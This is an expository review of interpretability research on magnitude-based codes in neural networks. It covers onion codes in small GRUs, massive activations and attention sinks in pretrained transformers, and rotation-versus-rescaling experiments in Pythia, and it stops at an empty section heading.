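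The edit worked 87 per cent of the time at 64 channels, compared with 1 per cent for the bigram intervention. The comparison is fair because both change one symbol at a time. The position-subspace test is harder because it replaces about half the list at once. As a control, Csordás and colleagues set γ and β to 1 instead of learning them, and accuracy fell to 21 per cent. Some scaling remains in this setting, because β·j still grows by one with each position, but the drop shows that the edit depends on having the right scales.

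The larger networks' high scores in the last column call for caution, because these networks also have position subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that all the networks open their gates first and then close them in order, so a smooth scaling can approximate even sharp closures. The formula also gives every channel its own g, γ, β and b. If some channels are large only for early positions and others only for later ones, the scales nearly give each position its own set of channels, as in the linear design. A successful onion edit is therefore not enough to establish an onion code. The stronger evidence is that the edit succeeds where both linear interventions fail.

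Results from probes support the same conclusion. Csordás and colleagues trained several decoders to recover the list from the final state of networks with 64 channels, and repeated this on the networks trained without feedback.

| Decoder | Trained with feedback | Trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Small nonlinear network (MLP) | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
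| New GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The onion probe follows the same steps as the worked example. A small classifier picks the dominant symbol, and the probe subtracts that symbol at the scale for its position, then repeats. The classifier includes a LayerNorm step, which isn't strictly necessary but made training much faster.

A linear score of 0.01 is below the 1 in 30 expected from guessing a single symbol, so the scores must measure accuracy on whole lists. The probe may well have read the first symbol correctly, as the worked example suggests. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion code. That is too strong, since the new GRU without feedback recovered a quarter of the lists and, in principle, a large enough nonlinear network could pick out each band of values. But the gap between 0.25 and 0.98 is wide, and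 it nearly disappears in the networks that learned without feedback.

### Why small networks use the code

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of dimensions. By their count, a network that gives every combination of symbol and position its own direction needs 300 directions, though 30 symbols and nine positions make 270. A state with 64 channels can't keep that many directions perpendicular to one another. An onion code needs only 30 directions, one per symbol, and uses scale to encode position.

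The paper's control experiment weakens the explanation that the networks lacked room. The networks without feedback also had 64 channels and the same 270 combinations to store, yet they solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe could read 89 per cent of their lists. So 64 channels are enough for a mostly linear code. Lack of room is a more plausible explanation at 48 channels, where the networks without feedback did noticeably worse at the task and those with feedback still scored 95 per cent.

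The two sets of networks differ in whether they have feedback. It seems that a small network with feedback can leave the later symbols unreadable at first, because it removes the earlier symbols that obscure them before it has to read the later ones. A network without feedback has to keep the later symbols readable some other way. Among networks that could use an onion code, the ones that actually do may then be those that are short of room.

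Work on recurrent memory also suggests that the decoder matters. *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025) studied networks that had to output each input after a fixed delay. In a purely linear network with two channels, the best arrangement was an inward spiral, in which each step shrinks and rotates a stored input. For example, if each step halves the vector and turns it by 90 degrees, an input at (1, 0) moves to (0, 0.5) and then to (−0.25, 0). An input's age therefore changes both its scale and its direction. A linear readout needs the change in direction because, if inputs only shrank, every age would lie on one line and the readout could not isolate the input that was due.

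According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which covers a later version of this work, a network that holds d features for a delay of τ steps must distinguish d(τ + 1) pairs of feature and age. If the readout ignores negative values, the network benefits from keeping waiting inputs in directions that give negative readout values, then rotating each one towards the readout when it is due. Changing direction is therefore another way to hide items until they are needed.

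### Does the onion code defeat the linear account?

Olah's first property, that features combine by addition, still holds, because the state is a sum with one term for each stored symbol. The successful edits support this, since they change one term and usually leave the others intact.

His second property, that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity, fails in the worked example. The vector for "a at position 2" is (0.1, 0). Multiplying it by ten gives (1, 0), the vector for "a at position 1", so the network would output "a" first instead of second.

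When no symbol repeats in a list, the coefficient of a could be read as an intensity that measures how soon a is due, with larger values meaning sooner. This reading fails when symbols repeat, because a coefficient of 1.01 means that a appears at positions 1 and 3, not that a is due slightly sooner than first. Repeats were common in the experiment, since about three in four random lists of nine symbols contain at least one.

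Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, and the onion code has only the first. Each onion state is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of symbol and position, but the weights can't each be recovered with a probe vector.

The best reply available to a defender comes from the fitted scales. They differ from channel to channel, so two stored copies of the same symbol need not be exactly parallel. Suppose a symbol has the vector (1, 1), and the scale falls by half at each position in one channel and to a tenth in the other:

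- at position 1 it becomes (0.5, 0.1), at an angle of 11 degrees
- at position 2 it becomes (0.25, 0.01), at an angle of 2 degrees

These directions differ slightly. A linear probe with the vector (5, −25) could tell them apart, because it gives exactly 0 for the copy at position 1 and exactly 1 for the copy at position 2. In this version every combination has its own direction, so the strong linear representation hypothesis still holds, at least as literally stated.

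The probe vector in the example has a length of about 25, so it magnifies any noise in the state by the same factor. Separating nine positions would take far more extreme weights, and with 30 symbols sharing 64 channels, there will be plenty of interference to magnify. The linear probe's score of 0.01 suggests that no workable set of weights exists in the trained networks. Under this reply, features can still be directions, but probes and similar tools could no longer be expected to find them, which was the reason for wanting the claim.

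Csordás and colleagues describe the copies as having the same direction but give no measured angles, so it is unclear how nearly parallel they are. The channels may differ, because the networks could use the code even with bf16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. In the stripped-down model, with its ratio of 0.4, the eighth and ninth symbols would have scales of 0.0016 and 0.0007, and rounding would erase them from any channel that already held a 1. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the networks get around this by spreading the list over many redundant channels. If those channels faded at different rates, the copies would not be quite parallel.

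The intervention partly meets the test set out earlier, because it shows that the network uses what is stored at each scale. The intervention's scales were also fitted to the network's own states. But it changes which symbol is stored at a given scale without rescaling any symbol. A more direct experiment would enlarge a stored symbol from the scale of position 2 to that of position 1 and check that the network outputs it first. The present results make that outcome very likely but do not demonstrate it.

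### One feature in the sign, another in the size

A small network from 2026 comes closer to that direct experiment. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published it for a competition called *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The network reads a short text and predicts eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text mentions a food or is phrased as a question. At a particular layer, which holds 64 numbers per text, the network represents seven of these properties linearly. Entrants had to find the eighth and explain how the network represents it.

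The exception is whether the text mentions a country. A linear probe on the 64 numbers does no better than guessing, while a small nonlinear probe is almost always right. The information lies along the direction that the network also uses for food. If p is the centred projection of a text's activation onto that direction, then roughly

| | p is small | p is large |
|---|---|---|
| p is positive | food and a country | food, no country |
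| p is negative | a country, no food | neither |

The sign of p indicates whether a text mentions food, and its size indicates whether it mentions a country. The two properties were unrelated in the test texts, so this result does not depend on foods and countries tending to appear together. Adding a second dimension makes the country reading slightly more accurate. In the resulting plane, texts that mention a country lie near the centre, surrounded by the others.

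Changing only an activation's distance from that centre changes the network's answer. When one entrant moved the activations for texts without a country inwards, keeping their direction in the plane the same, the network's prediction for country flipped 82 per cent of the time. Moving the activations for texts with a country outwards flipped it 99 per cent of the time. The other seven predictions hardly changed.

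On the positive side of the axis, lengthening the vector therefore changes its content from "food and a country" to "food, no country". If "no country" were a feature whose intensity is the distance from the centre, it would have to point one way in texts about food and the opposite way in all others. That would conflict with the requirement of Elhage and colleagues that a feature's meaning should not depend on the values of other features.

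The next layer can easily decode this. Along a single axis, two neurons can recover the size of p, because |p| = ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p). In the plane, the network does something similar with neurons that switch on across lines facing different directions, which makes country linearly decodable again.

This network is weak evidence of how often such codes arise. BlueDot presents it as an exception to how most networks work and does not explain how it was trained. The network also shows signs of design. Just before the layer's ReLU step, a linear probe can read country well, mostly from 53 neurons whose values are negative for nearly every text. ReLU sets those negative values to zero, which removes the linear copy of country and leaves only the one in the size of p. The GRUs are better evidence because their onion code emerged from ordinary training on a task that nobody had designed to produce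 it.

### Counters and stacks

Recurrent networks can also use the size of an activation to count. An LSTM, a relative of the GRU, can add a fixed amount to its memory cell at each step, so a cell that adds 1 for every symbol holds 5 after five symbols. A GRU cannot count without limit in this way, because its update takes a weighted average of values between −1 and 1, which always stays in that range. It can still count by approaching a limit in ever smaller steps, such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, but larger counts become hard to tell apart.

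*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) examined GRUs and LSTMs that had learned to produce as many symbols as they had just seen, and used interventions to locate an internal variable for the count. In GRUs trained on a version of the task that used the same symbol for input and output, a rotation of the state aligned poorly with the count, but a more general linear map raised the interventions' success rate above 95 per cent. Linear methods can therefore find the count, but this does not establish that the network stores it as a size along one direction.

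Even if it did, the linear account could treat the count as an ordinary intensity, since five is more than four.

A single number can hold a stack, a list whose items are added and removed only at the top, in its decimal digits. Adding the digit d to a stack q gives (q + d)/10, so adding 1 to an empty stack gives 0.1, and adding 2 on top gives 0.21. The top item is the first decimal digit, and multiplying by ten and subtracting that digit removes it, which brings 0.21 back to 0.1. Theorists have used versions of this construction since the 1990s to prove that recurrent networks with exact arithmetic can carry out any computation. The size of the number does not represent an intensity, since 0.21 is not a stronger version of 0.12.

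An onion code stores its list in much the same way, with the first symbol corresponding to the top digit. But theorists chose the weights for their stacks by hand and assumed unlimited precision, while the GRUs learned their code through training and ran it on ordinary hardware.

### Larger models

In the GRU experiments, the onion code seems to be characteristic of small networks, since the largest ones had enough channels for position subspaces and used them. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large language models might face the same pressure, because they too must fit many features into few dimensions. That argument assumes that a shortage of dimensions leads to the onion code, an assumption that the results from the networks without feedback already call into question.

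The code also suits only some kinds of memory. Items must be read in order of scale, largest first, which works for repeating a list in order (or in reverse, if the newest item is largest). To read the seventh item first, a model would have to remove six others. Language models often need to look up one item out of order. A transformer can do this directly because attention reads from the separate vectors of earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a whole list into one vector. Normalisation layers would not prevent a transformer from using the code, however, since rescaling a vector leaves the ratios between the items' scales unchanged.

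So far nobody seems to have found an onion code in a pretrained language model. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no case in which such a model represented a causal variable nonlinearly. Geiger had worked on the GRU study, so he had reason to look for one. The 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists onion codes only for GRUs. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, has since reported a nonlinear feature in two pretrained chat models, but did not show that the feature depends on activation magnitude.

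State-space models are a more natural place to look, and Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with these models in mind. Like GRUs, state-space models such as Mamba compress the past into a state of fixed size. *Beyond State Capacity* describes Mamba's update, which multiplies the old state by a decay factor e^(ΔA) and adds the new input with a weight proportional to Δ. A high Δ nearly erases the old state in favour of the new input, and a low Δ preserves it, much like the gate of a GRU.

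According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), Mamba computes Δ from the current token's representation alone, whereas a GRU's gate also depends on the previous state. A GRU can therefore close its gates gradually over the course of a list, even if every symbol is the same. A Mamba layer can do the same only if earlier layers have added some information about position to the representation it receives.

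Without that, older inputs fade. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites a finding that a token's influence in Mamba decays exponentially with distance. This decay would provide the scales for an onion code, with the newest item at the largest scale. But such a code also requires that a token keep the same direction as it ages, and that later steps use the difference in scale to tell old from new. Decay alone doesn't establish either, and it may just be forgetting.

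Comparisons based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cannot settle the question. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a small Mamba model and matched its features with those of Pythia, a transformer, over ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They classed 99.98 per cent of the Mamba features as aligned with a Pythia feature. The threshold was an overlap of 0.35, on a scale where 1 means that two features are active on exactly the same tokens. They chose this threshold after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and they had no baseline for the overlap expected by chance.

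Two limits are more serious for a scale code. They recorded activations from the residual stream between layers, not from the recurrent state where Mamba keeps its memory of the past. They also reduced each feature to on or off before comparing. In the worked example, the coefficient of a is 1.01 for the list a, b, a and 0.11 for b, a, a, and both would have counted as "on".

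## Very large activations in pretrained transformers

Pretrained language models may not use onion codes, but their activations do differ enormously in size. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in a transformer's residual stream, which they called massive activations, are far larger than all the others, sometimes 100,000 times larger. If features lie along arbitrary directions, no single coordinate should stand out like this.

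### Where they occur

Sun, Chen and colleagues count an entry in a hidden state as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in that hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta with 4,096 entries per token, the median size is about 0.2 and the largest entries exceed 2,000. A short sentence produces about 40,000 entries at a middle layer, of which at most four are massive. The massive entries are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

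Massive activations occur at different coordinates in other models. In LLaMA2-13B they occur at coordinates 2100 and 4743, and only on the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B they occur on the first token and also on words such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-7B they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly the same size until layer 30 of 32.

These very large activations also barely change from one text to the next. Over 100 texts, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, about 5.5 per cent of their average size. A smaller activation, still in the top 1 per cent by size, averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

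Many models also have coordinates, often called outlier features, that are moderately large at nearly every token. These are distinct from massive activations. LLaMA2-7B has ten outlier features by a common definition, and massive activations occur in none of them.

### Removing them and fixing them at their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether LLaMA2-7B uses its massive activations by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Setting the massive activations to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69 to 37 per cent. Fixing them at their average over many texts had almost no effect.

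As a control, they zeroed the same number of median-sized entries, which did no harm. This control is weak because changing an entry from 0.2 to zero hardly alters the vector. Comparing the effects of setting the large entries to zero and to their average is more informative. It shows that the model depends on these entries being large but not on how they vary from text to text.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on many more models. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text. The two LLaMA2 rows come from the original study, and the others come from the repeat.

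| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Fixing the entries at their average was harmless in all of these models, but zeroing them was catastrophic in some. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be damaged. The damage tended to be worst where the large values appear abruptly, stay level and vanish abruptly, though Gemma-7B was an exception. They also found massive activations at words with more content, such as "polished" and "cold", in Falcon-7B and some Gemma 3 models. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

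### How a feed-forward layer writes them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the large values to one or two early blocks, usually MLP (feed-forward) blocks. Later blocks add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same coordinates, so the running total in the residual stream stays large. Near the end of the network, another block or two cancel the large values by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

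The MLP block in these models multiplies two quantities inside each neuron. For a normalised input h, it computes

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate·h) ⊙ (W_up·h))

Here the three W's are weight matrices, and SiLU(u) = u/(1 + e^(−u)) is a smooth version of ReLU, close to u when u is large and positive and close to zero when u is large and negative. Suppose one channel of the input has a large value x, and a neuron's two weights for this channel are a and b. The neuron's value is about SiLU(ax)·bx. If ax is large and positive, this is about ab·x², so tripling x multiplies the result by nine. If ax is large and negative, the result is about zero.

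*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) identified a channel that has this effect, which is channel 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, the channel's value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other tokens. Every other channel was below 2 in absolute value at the first token. The paper proved that as the channel's value x grows, the block's output approaches x² times a fixed vector. For channel 894, a single neuron supplies nearly all of that vector, and its output weights are concentrated on the coordinates where massive activations appear, so an input of about 9 produces an output of about 400.

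They confirmed this by feeding the block random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number into channel 894, but not when they moved it into either of two other channels. They found a corresponding channel in five more models with up to 32 billion parameters. In some of these models, the trigger is a large negative value.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues had already derived a quadratic formula by assuming that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged at these tokens. Mao and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output, which is 1 when both have the same direction. It was 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mao and colleagues' own derivation avoids this assumption by allowing SiLU to switch some neurons off.

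A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends entirely to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this map turns almost any token towards the direction that triggers the MLP block. In the seven models they tested, at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Something similar happens to full stops and line breaks, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

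### What normalisation leaves of the token

Each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so a very large entry is scaled down before the block receives it. For example, if a vector has 4,096 entries of size 1 and one is raised to 2,000, the mean of the squares becomes (2,000² + 4,095)/4,096, or about 978. RMSNorm, with all gains set to one, divides every entry by the square root of this mean, about 31.3. The large entry becomes about 64, and the others shrink from 1 to about 0.03.

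RMSNorm cannot output an entry larger than √4,096 = 64, so the large entry has almost reached its limit. Raising its input value to 4,000 would leave its output at 64 and halve the other outputs to 0.016. Beyond this point, increasing the entry does almost nothing except shrink the token's other entries after normalization.

The same calculation with the average values from LLaMA2-7B turns 2,557 and −1,507 into about 55 and −32, and an entry of 0.2 into 0.004. If both large entries were 5 per cent bigger, the first two results would be the same, because the ratio between the entries would not change. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the token was. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B had clearly different directions before the early MLP block and almost identical ones after it.

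### From a fixed vector to an attention sink

Each attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from every token it can attend to, then scores each key by its dot product with the query. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, with each weight proportional to e raised to the score. The head then sums the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

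A token with massive activations enters the block as a nearly fixed vector, so its key is nearly fixed too, and a head can learn queries that match it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B these tokens tend to get slightly positive attention scores, while most others get negative ones. If one token scores 1 and a hundred others score −6, for example, the one token receives about 92 per cent of the attention. A token that attracts attention like this although its content is of little use is called an attention sink.

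The value vectors of these tokens are also nearly fixed, so a head that attends to the sink adds almost the same vector every time. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as a way of building a bias, a term that does not depend on the input. This bias may be useful because a head's attention shares must add up to one. A head with nothing relevant to retrieve still has to attend to something, and it can attend to the sink with almost no effect.

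Mao and colleagues tested the link by overwriting channel 894 at the first token of ten sentences. Normally the first token received 89 per cent of the attention in the next attention block. When they set the channel to −7.5 or below, the share fell to about 46 per cent. At −25, they confirmed that the massive activations had disappeared. Some of the remaining share is unavoidable, since the first token can only attend to itself. In a ten-token sentence, evenly spread attention would give the first token 29 per cent.

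However, the share stayed near 89 per cent at every setting down to −2.5, a range that includes ordinary tokens' values in this channel. Removing the first token's unusual value therefore did not remove the sink. The channel can trigger massive activations, but it is not their only cause, and other channels can apparently sustain the sink.

### Models trained without massive activations

Massive activations cause a practical problem for engineers, who often store activations in few bits, with many entries sharing one scale. If 8-bit numbers have to cover −2,000 to 2,000, neighbouring values are about 16 apart, and an entry of 0.2 rounds to zero. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes this loss of resolution as a problem for low-bit inference.

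Several groups have therefore trained new models with changed architectures. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, and *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 15 billion, trained at Alibaba. Both groups tried gates, which multiply part of an attention head's computation by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the tokens. Another change, DynamicTanh, replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately, so one huge entry cannot shrink the others.

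| Model | Largest activation | Sink measure | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 7B, normalised outputs, queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| 7B, DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| 7B, gated attention | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| 15B, standard | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| 15B, gated attention output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| 15B, gated values | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |

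The two groups used different measures and test texts, so only models of the same size can be compared. At each size, the models with much smaller activations did at least as well as the standard one. The gates in the 15B model added parameters, but adding as many through extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95.

Sinks can also occur without massive activations. The DynamicTanh model had the highest sink measure of the 7B models, although its largest activation was only 153. Gating the attention output removed both sinks and massive activations, probably because a gate can turn off a head's output without a sink. This suggests that standard models develop massive activations mainly to produce sinks, which they use mainly in place of gates.

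Some general-purpose models also lack very large activations. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found no activation above 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention. They also found no massive activations in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which gives each head a learned sink that is not a token.

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, and massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance. Owen and colleagues also made them disappear this way, but their model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they made the same change to a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, the largest activation instead rose from 1,416 to 1,512. Combining the extra key and value with a method that limits the variance of the weights reduced the largest activation to 158 and raised average accuracy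 on their tests from 50.3 to 52.0 per cent.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues make the best case that large values are needed. When they capped every entry of the residual stream at 100 during training, a standard model with 2 billion parameters failed to train. The cap also affected the moderately large values that occur at nearly every token, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of massive activations. But with gated attention, the model trained even with a cap of 10, and its loss was only 0.003 higher than without the cap. A standard model seems to depend on large values because it has no other way to perform their function.

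The groups disagree about DynamicTanh. Qiu, Huang and colleagues got a loss of 2.22 with it and 1.96 without it, a much bigger gap than expected from the 7B results. Their DynamicTanh model trained only at about a ninth of the standard learning rate, so the training setup may explain some of the difference.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tried another way to make large values unnecessary. A model uses its residual stream both as working space and to read out its answer, so Vemula gave small models a separate, protected stream for the answer. A large coordinate formed there anyway, concentrated on the first token, and Vemula concludes that it has a function. The evidence is limited because the largest coordinate in the standard model was on average only 28 times the median, far below a factor of 1,000. Normalising queries and keys also cut this ratio to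 7 at about the same perplexity, which suggests that the model could do without the large coordinate.

### A bias, a marker or a use for size itself

Researchers have interpreted massive activations in three ways, which differ on the earlier test of whether the network uses natural differences in size to distinguish one content from another.

On the first reading, a massive activation is a bias term and represents no feature. The model uses it at its natural size, but a constant cannot distinguish one content from another. Two findings support this reading: fixing the activation at its average does no harm, and in GPT-OSS a learned parameter takes its place. However, the value is constant only among tokens that have it, and at most tokens the same coordinates hold ordinary values. The value also varies in diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise in steps. *Awakening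 Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the size of their massive activations depends mainly on the step and hardly at all on the text prompt. Because the steps have a natural order, the linear account could treat this size as an intensity.

On the second reading, a massive activation is a marker with two states, sink or not. In LLaMA2-7B, the two values average 2,557 and −1,507 and have a roughly fixed ratio, so they define one direction, (0.86, −0.51) in those two coordinates. Sink tokens have a coefficient of about 2,970 along this direction, and other tokens have one near zero, so a linear probe with a single threshold could separate them. The model depends on the marker having its natural size, but a larger coefficient doesn't represent anything different, so this is an ordinary linear feature with an unusually large coefficient.

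The experiment on channel 894 supports this. By the quadratic formula, raising the channel from 8.8 to 25 should make the massive activations about eight times larger, but the first token's share of attention did not change. An effect that levels off is compatible with magnitude representing intensity. The linear account does not explain why the direction should lie so close to the coordinate axes, but it does not rule that out.

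On the third reading, the large size has an effect that a smaller coefficient could not have. The normalisation example gives this some support. If the large entry were 30 instead of 2,000, it would still be easy to detect, but RMSNorm would leave the other entries at about 0.9, and the next block could still read the token's content. The third reading fits poorly with the linear account's picture of features that a later layer can read independently, because one coefficient determines how strongly every other feature reaches the next block.

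It still fails the test, because the large activation hides other content without replacing it with different content. The other coefficients remain in the residual stream and regain their normal weight once a late block cancels the large entry. The entry's effect on the next block also depends on its size relative to the rest of the vector, which the vector's direction already determines. The models trained without massive activations show that other mechanisms can serve the same function, even if standard models depend on size for it.

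In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026), Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues propose another role for size. They argue that a dominant entry moves an activation away from the thresholds at which neurons switch on or off, so small changes to the input flip fewer neurons. When they zeroed the six largest activations in a small language model, Pythia-160M, the share of its predictions that survived a deliberate disturbance of the input fell from 6.6 to 1.0 per cent. When they zeroed six random entries instead, it fell to 6.1 per cent.

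Zeroing the largest entries also cut the model's accuracy from 41 to 21 per cent, so some of the lost stability may reflect damage to the model. The proof assumes ReLU neurons and requires the entry to exceed a certain size. In a transformer that normalises each block's input, no block can receive an entry above √n, which limits how far extra size can move the activation from a threshold.

The absolute length of the vector may matter simply because later updates barely turn a long vector. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a vector of length 2,970 by only about 0.02 degrees, so a sink token's vector can keep its direction through dozens of blocks. If the vector were divided by 1,000, the next block would receive almost the same input, but later updates could turn the vector and the token might stop being a sink. Zeroing the large entries does not test this, because it changes the vector's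 direction as well as its length.

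## Experiments on the length of activations in transformers

Normalisation removes the length of an activation vector from each block's input, but length can still affect a transformer's output because the blocks add to the unscaled residual stream. Researchers measure this effect by changing the length of vectors without changing their direction and recording how the output changes.

### How a change of length becomes a change of direction

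Let f(norm(h)) be the vector that a block adds when the stream holds h. Normally the stream becomes h + f(norm(h)). If an experimenter first multiplies h by a positive number α, the block still receives norm(h) and adds exactly the same vector, so the stream becomes

αh + f(norm(h))

Adding the same vector turns a longer vector less, so the direction of the sum depends on α. Normalisation removes the change of length before it can affect the first block's output, but it does not remove the resulting change of direction, which can affect the next block.

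Dividing the new stream by α gives h + f(norm(h))/α and doesn't change the prediction, because later blocks and the output layer all read normalised copies. The same step works at every later block. So if we ignore the tiny constant ε, multiplying a token's vector by α has the same effect on the prediction as dividing everything that later blocks add to that token by α. Those additions hardly matter when α is very large, and when α is very small, the old content affects the prediction only through its influence on the next block.

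Vectors in the residual stream also get longer as they pass through a model. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L layers each add an independent random vector of length one, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so its length is about √L. After 64 layers the length is about 8, and adding a perpendicular vector of length one turns the sum by only about 7 degrees. To overwrite the stream, the next layer would need an output of length about 8.

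Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that the length of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B grew rapidly, while the layers' outputs grew more slowly. A model could compensate with larger weights in its later layers, but most training includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Relative to the stream, the layers' contributions held steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Growth in the stream's length alone would produce a gradual decline, so the sharp drop probably has another cause as well.

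A block also cannot adjust its output to the length of a particular token's vector, because normalisation has removed that information. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a layer can at best match its output to the average length across tokens, so it changes unusually long vectors too little and unusually short ones too much.

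All this counts against a strict direction-only account of the residual stream, but not against the linear account, in which h and 2h already differ in intensity. Experiments are needed to determine how much the difference matters in practice.

### Rotation and rescaling over the same distance

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared changes of length with changes of direction in Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers. A large rotation would obviously do more harm than a tiny rescaling, so they made both changes move the vector by the same distance δ. To rescale, they multiplied h by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, choosing the sign at random. To rotate, they picked a random direction perpendicular to h and turned h towards it by the angle

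θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

which leaves the length unchanged. Vectors in the layers they studied usually had lengths between 15 and 25. For a vector of length 20, a distance of 5 means multiplying by 0.75 or 1.25, or turning by about 14 degrees. They changed every token's vector in this way at each layer from 8 to 15.

They then measured the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on 281 sentences from Wikipedia and its accuracy on subject-verb agreement. The agreement test used 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and the model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Before any change, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy was 89.5 per cent.

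| Distance | Rise in loss, rescaling | Rise in loss, rotation | Accuracy lost, rescaling | Accuracy lost, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | | |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | | |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

At distance 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. Rescaling reduced accuracy on grammatical agreement more than rotation did, and by far more at distance 5. Neuropsychologists call a pattern like this a double dissociation and treat it as evidence of separate functions. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate roles, with length mattering more for syntax.

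Rotation increased the loss more than rescaling did, as the linear account would predict. Turning a vector by 14 degrees keeps 97 per cent of the original and adds a random vector about a quarter as long, which interferes a little with every feature. Rescaling adds no other vector and changes the intensity of every feature by the same factor.

The two changes are also matched in distance only at the point where they are made. With δ set to 5, the rotated vectors had moved 124 from their original positions by the last layer, and the rescaled ones only 39. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this difference contributes to the gap in loss, but they also take it as a sign that the network handles the two kinds of error differently.

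The agreement result is harder to explain. At distance 10, rotation raised the loss to about 11.2, slightly worse than the 10.8 a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Yet the rotated model still preferred the grammatical sentence 77 per cent of the time. Presumably the damage was similar for both sentences in a pair and largely cancelled when the model's two probabilities were compared, whereas the loss involves no comparison that could cancel it.

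Rescaling may have lost that protection because the choice between stretching and shrinking was random for each perturbation. The activations for one sentence of a pair may sometimes have been stretched while those for the other were shrunk. That could change which sentence the model preferred, even if length has nothing to do with grammar. Repeating the test with the same factors for both sentences would settle this.

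### Does length carry syntax?

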